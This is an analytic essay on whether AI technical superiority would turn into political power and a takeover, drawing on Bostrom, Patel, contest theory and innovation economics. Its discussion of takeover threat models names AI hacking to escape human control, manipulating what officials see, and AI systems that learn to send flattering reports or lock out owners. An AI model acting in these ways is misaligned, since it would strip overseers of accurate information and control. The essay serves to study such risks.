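# Does narrow technical superiority translate into social and political power?

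## The question and why AI takeover arguments depend on it

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, rather than people, hold lasting control over what happens to humanity. People who think a takeover is possible usually expect AI to become far better than any human at science, engineering and software, and infer that a system with such skill would also come to control people and institutions. For centuries, technical advantages have sometimes but not always brought power to inventors, engineers and armies. These cases can help us assess the inference, so we don't have to rely on intuitions about machines that nobody has built yet.

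In his essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (16 May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel added that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. The definition makes intelligence and power the same thing, so nobody who uses it can ask whether one leads to the other.

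Intelligence could instead mean something closer to skill with abstract concepts, roughly what IQ tests measure. But Patel observes, "The physicists are not running the world," and guesses that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of ability than with height. Games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading evidence here because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning and little else. Outside games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority.

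Patel grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but thinks that the way AI improves at present, through training on specific valuable tasks such as coding, has no strong connection with power. A handful of presidents and dictators cannot show that ability is unimportant, because a trait can be close to a requirement for high office and still be a poor predictor of who reaches it. Population records like Sweden's are therefore better evidence on this point than anecdotes.

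Patel also argues that ability benefits groups more than individuals. Following the economist Garett Jones, Patel notes that a person's IQ predicts their income only modestly, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. The proposed reason is spillover: more able societies save more, cooperate more and can organise the production of things like semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. The comparison between countries is weak evidence about causes, since rich countries also feed and school their children better, which raises test scores. The Trevithick example doesn't depend on that comparison, but a single case proves little. Patel likewise forecasts that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways,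 rather than a single AI outthinking the world. Even so, people might no longer control an economy in which automated firms have beaten all the others.

### Terms

Technical superiority means being much better than rivals at science, engineering, software or making weapons and tools. Richard Trevithick had it over most steam engine builders of his day. Such superiority is narrow when it comes without equal superiority in persuading, leading, bargaining or judging people. For example, programs that predict the shapes of proteins do so better than any biologist but cannot bargain.

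Political power is the ability to decide what institutions do and to have those decisions obeyed, even against opposition. A parliament has this power when it raises a tax and even people who campaigned against the tax pay it. Much of that obedience rests on legitimacy, the widespread belief that someone has the right to give orders, which leads people to obey without being forced. On the day a new American president is inaugurated, for example, the armed forces switch from obeying the old president to obeying the new one without anyone having to threaten them.

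The power to destroy is the ability to damage or disable, while the power to govern is the ability to get lasting cooperation from people and organisations. Hackers who black out a city have shown the power to destroy. Their skill at breaking into control systems does not secure any of the cooperation needed to keep the same city lit for ten years, which takes engineers who turn up for work, customers who pay their bills and courts that enforce the supply contracts.

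In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define "power" more broadly, as the ability to modify one's environment. On that definition, better technology brings more power almost automatically. They read human history this way, arguing that modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Political power is narrower, since a mining company that can flatten a mountain can still lose a planning dispute with the village below it.

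### The takeover inference, step by step

Written out, the argument from technical skill to takeover needs four premises:

1. AI systems become far superior to people at technical work.
2. This superiority yields resources, weapons or influence.
3. The resources, weapons or influence suffice for control over institutions.
4. No one can stop the process in time.

Evidence from history, economics and AI experiments can test premise 3, and premise 2 to the extent that it supports premise 3. Premise 1 is a question for AI forecasters, and premise 4 depends mostly on speed and security. A complete argument also needs a reason why an AI would seek control, which depends on its goals rather than its abilities.

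Published versions of the argument tend to go through its middle quickly. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard case before criticising it. In that case, superhuman AI gradually comes to control the future because its far greater intelligence makes power and resources more available to it than to humans. This explanation combines premises 2 and 3. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known recent version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reduces their version to three steps, the second of which is that superhuman systems will gain a lot of power over the physical world. A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that the two writers leave unsettled. The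 doubt has since reached a general audience, as in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an October interview with Narayanan.

A good deal of policy depends on the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger in two steps, in which growing capability gives AI systems power and that power leads to a loss of human control. They say that people who fear superintelligence doubt anyone can keep a very capable system from acquiring power, and so rely on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view and would try to keep capability from turning into power. Limits on what an AI may own, sign or command would add a lot of safety if premise 3 is weak. If it is strong, such limits would at most delay a loss of control, and safety would depend almost entirely on getting the system's goals right.

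Arguments for the inference usually compare species. Bostrom (2016), in *Superintelligence* (first published in 2014), reasons that humans owe their dominant position to capabilities that other animals' brains lack. Machines that surpassed human brains in general intelligence could therefore become extremely powerful, and humanity's fate could come to depend on them as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, without a comparable gain in power. Davis suggested that a supercomputer may stand to us as an elephant stands to a mouse. *Superintelligence 8*, notes for an online reading group on the book, quotes this objection. Members of the group also objected that the ability to pass on knowledge may have set humans apart, since people 20,000 years ago had intelligence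 much like ours but very few of our powers. Another member answered that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet in a way that chimpanzees never did.

Both sides of that exchange are partly right, but gorillas are a poor guide to politics for a different reason, which is that people never needed their labour, taxes or consent. An AI that still relied on human electricians and chip factories would need many kinds of cooperation from the people it was supposed to dominate. The comparison would begin to fit only if the AI had replaced them and no longer needed that cooperation.

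### Bostrom's vocabulary

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two terms that most later writing on takeover uses. One of them, "decisive strategic advantage", means a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds two qualifications. First, the advantage is relative to its time, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. Second, domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction, because it could require safety from every existing and future attack. An AI that wrecked civilisation and perished with it would not have had a decisive strategic advantage. The concept therefore refers to the power to govern, or at least to suppress everyone else permanently, and evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe does not by itself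 show that AI could rule.

The other term is "cognitive superpower". Bostrom lists six that would matter to an AI trying to take control, and *Superintelligence 8* describes what each would be used for. The right-hand column sorts them by technical versus social skill, a distinction that is not Bostrom's.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Kind of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence | Technical |
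| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Technical |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Technical |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover | Mixed: making goods is technical, but selling them takes customers and legal permission |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Mixed: much of it consists of predicting what opponents will do |
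| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support, steering people's choices | Social |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system that beat every individual engineer would still fall short if the world's engineers together could match it. Bostrom also thinks that strength in a few narrow areas might be enough to take over much of the accessible universe, but that claim concerns a patient, unified agent with no opponents, while premise 3 concerns an agent with many. In Bostrom's takeover sequence, the AI also broadens its abilities before it moves against anyone. It first becomes the main force improving itself, and in that stage may acquire whichever superpowers it lacked.

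### How AI stands in December 2026

Premise 1 has already come true in parts of mathematics and software. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, counts this among hundreds of important results that AI has produced. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because it used AI. By Anthropic's count, its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Results elsewhere are uneven. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel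 quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still rates AI worse than people at almost everything, and says that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot replace a video editor. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel hosted in November, the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed only during the coming year.

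### Whether machines will share the human pattern

Patel's physicists lack power partly because human lives are short, and years spent on physics are years not spent in politics. An AI need not make that trade-off. A reader who replied to Patel's May essay argued that an AI with the right training could combine a great physicist's abstract understanding with Trump's intuitive grasp of people, and that thousands of copies of it could work together toward the same goals. The copies matter as much as the combination of skills, because Trevithick, as one man, could not do what Britain could. A model that runs in thousands of instances is already something like a workforce, so the gap between what ability does for an individual and what it does for a group may be much smaller for AI than for us.

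AI companies are aiming for both technical and social skill. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the subject, that the companies say they want to build a system that can do anything a person can, from theoretical physics to handling delicate social situations.

A narrow system could also lead to a broad one, an argument Patel has come to accept since the spring. Patel says GPT-6 is narrow, yet it does practically everything better than GPT-3 did. Researchers devised the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also proved good at generating images. So an AI that was unusually good at AI research alone could make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting system would be generally capable. Earlier in 2026 Patel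 would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but by November Patel expected it by 2030. Others think it could come sooner. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Christiano put the risk of takeover in that time nearer 10% than 1%. In the November debate, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

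If these forecasts are even roughly right, AI will remain narrow for a few years at most, and evidence about narrow experts will apply to it only during that time. This is the best reply to Patel's May essay, and a strong one, but it addresses only premise 1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is very close to the one he might have drawn in 2016. A decade of progress has made the expected abilities far more believable but has provided much less evidence about what such abilities would do to a government.

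One remaining difficulty is whether AI will gain social skill as readily as it gained mathematical skill. Patel's case for rapid progress relies on measures that a computer can check, but attempts to win over a cabinet or hold a coalition together give slow and noisy feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor make a bold prediction, which experiments can test, that AI will never do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that human performance is already near the limit of what is possible.

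Another problem is that the reply addresses only half of what Patel said. Patel claimed that people can have technical skill without social skill, but also made a claim about authority, which other people grant and which is not a skill. A perfect copy of Trump's mind on a server would have his instincts but not his office, and no general would follow its orders. Unless it could manage without human cooperation, it would have to win authority from the people who hold it or borrow it from an official willing to act on its advice. People have tried both many times, and there is a long record of how they fared, but nobody has yet governed without other people's cooperation.

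## Theories of how technical ability becomes power

How much a technical lead would help an AI gain authority depends on how skill turns into power, and theorists have at least four accounts of this. Economists who study conflict treat skill as multiplying the resources a side brings to a fight. A second account treats skill as one ingredient of power that is of little use without the others. In a third, skill matters less than people's expectations about whom everyone else will obey. In a fourth, skill loses its value as plans grow longer. Nobody has measured the relevant quantities for AI, so any numbers used in these models are illustrative.

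### Contests

The economist Gordon Tullock devised the standard formula for a contest to study rent-seeking, the effort that firms and lobbyists put into winning favours from governments. In its general form, a side's chance of winning is

p = aᵐ / (aᵐ + bᵐ)

where a and b are the strengths of the two sides and m is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how much an advantage in strength affects the result. Strength here means resources multiplied by the quality with which a side uses them. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that battles, election campaigns, strikes and lawsuits all have this structure, and that p can also stand for a share of the prize. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, explain m in terms of noise. As m approaches zero the contest becomes a lottery, and as it grows without limit the stronger side always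 wins.

Suppose an AI has a hundredth of its human opponents' resources. If it uses each unit ten times as well as they do, its strength is a tenth of theirs. If it uses each unit 200 times as well, its strength is double theirs. Its chances of winning are then:

| AI's lead in quality | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 24% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 200 times | 59% | 67% | 89% |

A lead of exactly 100 would offset the shortage of resources and make the odds even at every m. A skilled but poor challenger does best in noisy contests if its lead is smaller than that, and in decisive ones if its lead is larger. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with m above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with m below 1 "poor-rewarding". Only the ratio of strengths matters in this formula, so an arms race that doubles both sides' resources does not change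 the odds.

These results depend on the assumption that quality multiplies resources before the exponent is applied. Jia and Skaperdas also give a version for built-in advantages, such as a defender's, in which the advantage multiplies the result after the exponent is applied. The two versions agree at m = 1, but at m = 3 a 200-fold lead of the second kind gives the AI a 0.02% chance of winning instead of 89%. Forecasts of an AI conflict therefore depend heavily on whether better technology makes each extra machine count for more or only gives a fixed advantage to whatever force the AI already has.

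The British engineer Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat, published during the First World War, describe an advantage of the second kind. If every soldier can fire at every enemy, each side loses soldiers at a rate equal to the number of enemies times their effectiveness. Under the resulting rule, known as Lanchester's square law, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. A side outnumbered ten to one must therefore be a hundred times as effective per soldier to be evenly matched, and a side outnumbered a hundred to one must be 10,000 times as effective. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more people.

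In Lanchester's model of combat, 100 soldiers who are each 50 times as effective as their enemies lose to a force of 1,000, about 707 of whom survive. But if the thousand arrive in five separate groups of 200, the hundred beat every group and have about 77 soldiers left. Even in this very mechanical model, organisation can outweigh a large difference in skill, because the advantage of numbers depends on someone bringing the soldiers together. In hand-to-hand fighting, where a soldier can engage only one enemy at a time, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, so being ten times as effective is enough for the hundred to match the thousand.

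Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's equations as the extreme case of the contest formula, where m is infinite and the side with the greater adjusted strength is certain to win. The equations may be a fair approximation of a gunfight in the open, but they suit hacking badly because a single flaw can open every machine that runs the same software, however many there are. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends Tullock's formula with m = 1 for investment in cybersecurity, where partial successes are common. An AI can also turn skill into numbers by copying itself, as far as the chips it can use allow.

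So far both sides have committed fixed resources, but people who feel threatened can commit more. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer sides often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of what they own into the struggle. Suppose two sides own 70 and 30 units. Each divides its units between fighting and production, everything they produce goes into a common pot, and the contest formula divides the pot between them. At m = 1 the best choice for each side is to spend 25 units on fighting, so they split the remaining 50 equally and the richer side loses its advantage. At m = 5, where the contest is more decisive, the poorer side spends all 30 of its units on fighting, the richer spends about 38, and the richer takes about 76% of the pot, which is more than its original 70% share.

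This could help either side in a conflict over AI. An AI with few resources could devote all of them to gaining control, while people would still spend most of theirs on food, housing and medicine. But if people recognised the danger, they could move a great deal of money and labour into stopping the AI, and they would start with far more resources.

Hirshleifer's 1989 paper also gives a formula in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of the ratio. Under this formula, a side that doesn't fight still keeps something. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66 units of effort, and the other does best by committing none and keeping about 7% of the prize. Hirshleifer thinks this version fits conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Whether people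 would submit to an AI might likewise depend on what they expected to keep. They would have no reason to give in if they expected to die, but they might give in if they expected to lose only control and go on living comfortably.

Jia and Skaperdas found very little research that estimates these formulas from real conflicts, so no one can say with confidence what m would be in a conflict with an AI. The formulas also don't cover what happens after the fight. Hirshleifer notes that even a victor who meets no resistance must spend resources to find and extract the spoils. A victor who wants to run a country needs much more than spoils.

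### Skill and organisation as ingredients of power

Running a country takes both technical ability and organisation or authority. Whether a huge amount of technical ability can make up for a lack of organisation or authority depends on the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. The elasticity is high for oil and gas in a power station that can burn either, and zero for left and right shoes, because a thousand left shoes and one right shoe make only one pair.

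If the two ingredients carry equal weight, a standard formula for power is

P = (½Tʳ + ½Oʳ)^(1/r)

where the elasticity equals 1/(1 − r). When r is 0 the formula becomes the square root of T × O, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. Suppose an ordinary organisation has 1 unit of each ingredient, and therefore a power of 1. An AI with no more authority than that but with vastly more technical ability would have the power shown in the first two columns of results:

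| Elasticity | T = 1,000, O = 1 | T = 1,000,000, O = 1 | T = 1,000, O = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 500 | 500,000 | 505 |
| 2 | 266 | 250,500 | 303 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 32 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 2 | 2 | 20 |

If the elasticity of substitution between technical ability and authority is 0.5, multiplying technical ability by another thousand adds almost no power, while ten times the authority brings ten times the power. If the two are perfect substitutes, the extra authority hardly increases power.

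Much of the dispute about takeover is about which row of the table is right, though the participants seldom say so. Patel attributes an American president's power to the legitimacy of the office, which in effect is a choice of a row near the bottom. Bostrom's scenario, in which an AI makes its own money, weapons and surveillance systems, depends on a row near the top. There is a similar disagreement in business, where the economist David Teece argues that inventors profit little without complementary assets such as factories and distribution.

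History may be of limited help in choosing a row. The gaps in skill between people, or between armies, are usually closer to tenfold than a thousandfold. With T at 10 and O at 1, power is 5.5 for perfect substitutes, 3.2 for Cobb-Douglas and 1.8 for poor substitutes. So many other things affect who wins that a historian could easily mistake one of these for another. But at T = 1,000, the highest figure is 250 times the lowest. A record of human inventors and engineers who gained little power is therefore compatible with an AI gaining either a lot of power or almost none.

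The elasticity may also differ between kinds of power. It is probably high for the power to destroy, which a lone hacker can exercise, and low today for the power to govern, which depends on people who could stop working. Automation would raise the elasticity for governing, because technical ability replaces organisation in each job that a machine can do without a willing human. Our economy sits near the bottom of the table, but a fully automated one might sit near the top.

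Even if technical ability is a poor substitute for authority, an AI could still do harm, because it could work with someone who has what it lacks. If the AI in the bottom row worked with a government that had 1,000 units of authority and 1 of technical ability, they would have a power of 1,000 together, compared with 2 each on their own. The less one ingredient can replace the other, the more the two sides gain from working together, so officials would have strong reasons to bring a capable AI into government. The formula does not determine which of them would then be in charge.

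Dependence also gives the stronger party a reason for restraint. An online reworking of Hirshleifer's model, also titled *The Paradox of Power*, combines a production function of this kind with the contest formula, so that two sides fight over output they both help produce. If each side's work is hard to replace, a side that crushes its opponent gets a larger share of a much smaller total. An AI that needed human labour would have the same reason for restraint, but only while it needed that labour.

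### Authority as coordination

The previous model treats authority as a quantity, while the essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* distinguishes inherent power, which people possess in themselves, from power that others grant them. A billionaire's signature moves money because banks have agreed to respond to it, and the essay compares such people to holders of keys in a world full of locks. Intelligence then resembles what security experts call privilege escalation, which means gaining more access to a system than its owner meant to allow. The essay doubts that any individual has managed a drastic escalation since humans built such systems, but still expects that a sufficiently superior AI could. It also finds a weakness in the comparison with apes, because humans faced no such locks when they rose to dominance and an AI would face many.

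The most important barriers to turning technical ability into power are other people's expectations. An official obeys a president partly because he expects everyone else to obey, which would make refusing alone pointless and dangerous. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. It usually has more than one stable outcome, and the personal qualities of the people giving orders may have little to do with which one occurs.

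Suppose a newcomer claims command of a ministry with 100 officials, and the claim succeeds if at least 60 of them obey. Officials who obey gain 1 unit, such as a promotion, if the claim succeeds, but lose 4 if it fails, because they face prosecution. Those who refuse gain and lose nothing. An official should then obey only if the chance of success is above 80%. If everyone expects the others to obey, everyone obeys and the claim succeeds. If everyone expects the others to refuse, everyone refuses and the claim fails, so either expectation proves correct.

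If the claimant were far more able, so that a successful takeover of the ministry would bring each loyal official 10 units, the required chance of success would fall from 80% to 29%. But an official who expects all the others to refuse would still refuse, so even a brilliant claimant might command nobody. Greater skill makes the officials easier to win over, but they come over when a public event, such as an inauguration or a court ruling, changes what they expect of each other. Coup plotters try to seize broadcasting stations early for this reason: when everyone hears an announcement, each soldier knows that the others have heard it too.

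Technical skill could help the newcomer in this model in two ways. An AI that controlled what officials saw and read could make a failing claim look successful, at least for a time. AI could also reduce the number of people who have to agree. If machines did the work of 50 of the 100 officials and obeyed the newcomer, 10 human supporters would be enough instead of 60. If machines did the work of 60, the newcomer would need no human supporters. The outcome would then depend on who can give the machines orders, which is partly a technical matter.

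The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson similarly distinguish between de jure and de facto political power. De jure power comes from institutions, as when a constitution gives a parliament the right to set taxes. De facto power comes from what a group can do through means such as force, money or mass protest, and it depends on whether the group's members can act together. A crowd that could overthrow the government has de facto power even if none of its members can vote.

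Acemoglu and Robinson argue that de facto power often fades quickly, because crowds go home and armies disband, so people who hold it try to turn it into law while they can. This is how they explain the spread of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe. Elites who feared revolution could promise to share their wealth, but the poor had little reason to believe the promise would outlast the threat until they had the vote. De facto power can also offset a loss of legal power. On their reading, Southern landowners lost much of their legal power after the American Civil War but kept control through violence and economic pressure.

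A lead in technology gives its holder de facto power at best, and rivals may copy the technology within months. An AI, or the company that owned it, would therefore have good reason to exchange the lead for something more lasting, such as property, long contracts or a formal role in government. Rules about what an AI may own or sign would matter most before the lead had been turned into legal rights.

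### Unpredictability and long plans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that a system could gain authority through superior strategy, by planning moves that no human could anticipate. They accept for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform people in many fields, and they expect it to excel at hacking and scientific research. But they claim that extra ability helps most in short-term tasks whose results others can judge on their own merits, such as designing a bridge. It has diminishing returns in long-term strategy, they argue, because a world full of people reacting to one another is too unpredictable for elaborate plans.

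Barak and Edelman's main analogy is the weather forecast. Sophisticated models easily beat simple ones over a few days, but over longer periods both approach the accuracy of a rule of thumb. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, a forecaster who measures the present a thousand times more precisely can predict only about 20 days further ahead, because the error grows back after about ten doublings. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. They think that companies and countries behave enough like this to limit any strategist. They also cite Swedish army tests on which doctors scored higher than politicians and chief executives.

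They also see an obstacle in training, because an AI that learns by trial and error must sometimes succeed to learn anything. If each step of a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a 10-step plan succeeds 35% of the time and a 100-step plan about once in 38,000 attempts. A chess program can make many attempts by replaying a position, which isn't possible with a merger or an election.

Barak and Edelman test their view by imagining two ways to run a company with AI. In the first, human leaders use an AI advisor that simulates the effects of decisions and makes suggestions. It must justify its suggestions with reasons people can check, such as that selling a product at a loss will increase market share. In the second, an AI chief executive pursues a long-term strategy that no one else can understand. Its reasons may be like those for a queen sacrifice in chess, which can depend on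 so many possible replies that no short explanation exists. The company benefits only if everyone keeps obeying the AI, so its board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and doubt that a sensible board would agree to one.

A hostile AI with long-term plans would have to beat people who had powerful AI tools of their own. This is an improvement on scenarios in which an AI confronts unaided humans. But it assumes that the tools would keep serving their users, which would be doubtful if the tools and the hostile AI were copies of the same model.

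A footnote in the essay contains evidence against the advisor arrangement. For some years, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped once the programs became much stronger, presumably because the human no longer contributed anything. Human leaders with AI advisors might likewise stop contributing. If the advice were nearly always right, a leader who overruled it would usually do worse, and competition would favour leaders who approved it. They would keep their titles and legal power while the AI made most of the decisions.

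One reader of the essay also objected that an AI needs to find only one brilliant strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. The logic is sound, but an AI that tried several strategies would have to survive the failures, and a failed takeover attempt would make people more cautious. Another reader rejected the claim that scientists pursue short-term goals while leaders pursue long-term ones. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many companies plan only for the next quarter and many politicians only for the next election.

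The second objection is more damaging, and recent progress supports it. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model and when reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, had achieved little outside games. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that occupied people for decades. As with bridge design, others can check these results, however long the work took. The essay's argument is stronger if it is about how easily results can be checked instead of how long the work takes. It then predicts slow progress in politics, where feedback is poor, but not trouble with long projects in general.

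Barak and Edelman also argue that training on short tasks would not reliably produce long-term goals. Their example is a language model that repeats the word "blah" forever. After the first few repetitions, each new "blah" is easy to predict, so a model whose goal was a high total score over a long text might make a few bad predictions to reach the easy ones. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately. Barak and Edelman concede that training in short episodes could produce long-term goals by accident, but they expect avoiding this to be easier than giving good goals to a system built for long-term planning.

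However, people could lose control even if no system has a long-term goal. Suppose a company gives a thousand AI systems one day's work each, in hiring, purchasing and accounting, and rewards them according to the reports they file. If flattering reports earn more than accurate ones, the systems will learn to flatter, and the managers' understanding of the company will become less accurate until they can no longer control it, even though no system planned this. Short tasks can also have permanent effects. Changing an administrator's password takes a few seconds, and the owners may never regain access.

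Barak and Edelman propose building AI that works only over short horizons and using some of it to monitor the rest. This would help against an AI that schemes strategically. It would work against flattering reports only if people could check what the monitors told them, since monitors rewarded in the same way would learn to flatter too.

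## How much inventors and innovating firms gain from what they invent

An AI that could not win authority through clever strategy might still gain some by making itself or its owners rich, because money can pay for staff, lawyers, weapons and allies. Premise 2 of the takeover argument assumes that technical superiority yields such resources. Economists who have measured innovators' earnings mostly find that innovators keep a small part of the value they create. That part can still be a fortune when the total value is enormous, and a few firms keep far more than the average.

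### The innovator's share

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2004), estimates how much of the value of new technology went to innovators in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the extra profits a firm earns by innovating.

The model starts with a competitive industry. Suppose every firm can make a shirt for $10, so shirts sell for $10. Then someone finds a way to make them for $8. Nordhaus uses α for the fraction of the saving that the innovator keeps at first. If α is 7%, the shirt sells for $8.14, so the innovator earns 14 cents a shirt and the buyer saves $1.86. The innovator's 14 cents then shrinks as patents expire, competitors copy the method and better products arrive. If it shrinks at a rate λ of 20% a year, about 8 cents remain after three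 years and 2 cents after ten.

When an industry's productivity grows at a steady rate h, new innovations keep replacing the profits that old ones lose. The profit margin from innovation then settles at

αh / (λ − h)

With α at 7%, λ at 20% and productivity growth of 1% a year, the margin is about 0.4% of costs.

To estimate α, Nordhaus compared profit margins with productivity growth over the half-century. Margins widened only slightly when productivity grew quickly, whereas they would have widened a lot if innovators had kept most of the gains. Eight versions of the calculation put α between about 6% and 10%, and Nordhaus took 7% as the central estimate. He could not estimate λ from the same data, so he chose 20%, which is consistent with how long firms renew their patents. If λ were 40%, α would be between 14% and 21%. Estimated profits would change much less, because a larger initial share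 that disappears sooner adds up to roughly the same amount.

Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept 2.2% of the total present value of their innovations to society, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3% across the different versions. He assumed that the economy grows by 3% a year and discounted future profits by 10% a year. A rough check, which is not Nordhaus's own calculation, gives about 1.8%. After growth and discounting, the benefit to society shrinks by about 7% a year and the innovator's part of it by about 27%, so an innovator who starts with 7% of the benefit keeps 7% × 7/27 of its total present value.

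The estimate counts only profit above the normal return on an investment. A company that spends $10 billion on research and earns an ordinary return for that level of risk has gained nothing by this measure, even if it employs 50,000 people. Ignoring those employees is a serious omission in a report about power, because the company's executives can direct them whether or not it earns above-normal profits.

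National totals also don't show how profits shift between firms. If one company used a better product to take all its rivals' customers at the same profit margin, the total would not change, even though the company would have become a monopoly. The average also combines very different industries. Drug companies seem to capture a substantial part of the value of new medicines while their patents last. In farming, productivity has grown very fast without making farmers or farm equipment makers especially profitable.

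### Inventors, owners and co-workers

Most inventors work for someone else, so the profits a firm keeps from an invention still have to be divided. In *On the Returns to Invention within Firms*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2018) studied this division in Finland from 1988 to 2012, linking tax records to patent applications and to conscripts' intelligence test scores. The sample was men born in 1961 or later who worked in private companies. The researchers matched each inventor, and each co-worker of an inventor, with a man of similar age, education, region, firm size and test score who had never invented anything or worked with an inventor. They then compared how the two groups' pay changed.

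| Group | Rise in pay after the patent application | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors | 5% | 7.9% |
| Entrepreneurs | 28% | 44.6% |
| Blue-collar workers | 2.3% | 25.7% |
| White-collar workers | 2.1% | 21.8% |

An entrepreneur in this study is someone who owns at least half of the company. Blue-collar workers together get a quarter of the gain because there are many of them, though none of them becomes much richer. Inventors also earned about 4% more in the four years before the application, so some of their reward comes early.

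The figure for entrepreneurs is the least certain. It comes from a comparison of only about 1,100 people, and excluding firms with no data on the number of employees lowers it to 13%, which is not statistically significant. Entrepreneurs' pay also fell several years before the application, perhaps because they paid themselves less to finance the work. Part of their later gain may therefore be compensation for taking a risk.

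Nordhaus's 2.2% and the Finnish 8% can't be multiplied to find inventors' share of the value they create, because the first counts only exceptional profits, while the second is a share of increases in pay and leaves out shareholders who don't work at the firm. Still, both studies suggest that solving the technical problem is a poor way to get rich unless you also own the business.

An AI cannot legally own property, so it earns no salary for inventing something, and the proceeds go to whoever owns or rents it. To gain from its inventions, it would have to steal, or find a person or company willing to hold money on its behalf. Its technical superiority could therefore make its owner very rich long before the AI had any resources of its own.

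### Why followers often beat pioneers

David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* gives the most influential explanation of why innovating firms keep so little of the value they create. In his theory, a firm's share depends on how easily others can copy the innovation, whether the industry has settled on a standard design, and who controls the complementary assets, such as manufacturing and distribution, needed to sell the product.

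Most innovations are hard to keep from competitors, who can often design around a patent at modest cost. They are closer to the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best way to allocate resources that anyone can use after reading about it, than to Coca-Cola's syrup, whose formula the company has kept secret. In a young industry, firms try out competing designs, and a follower that improves on the pioneer's idea may produce the one that becomes standard. De Havilland's Comet, a British jet airliner, entered service in 1952, about six years before Boeing's 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws, and Boeing's design became dominant.

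Once there is a standard design, firms compete on price, and success depends on factories, distribution and service. Some of these assets are easy to hire. A company with a new running shoe can use almost any shoe factory. Others are specialized for the innovation, like the garages Mazda needed to repair its new rotary engine. An innovator whose product is easy to copy may have to give most of the profit to the firms that control these specialized assets.

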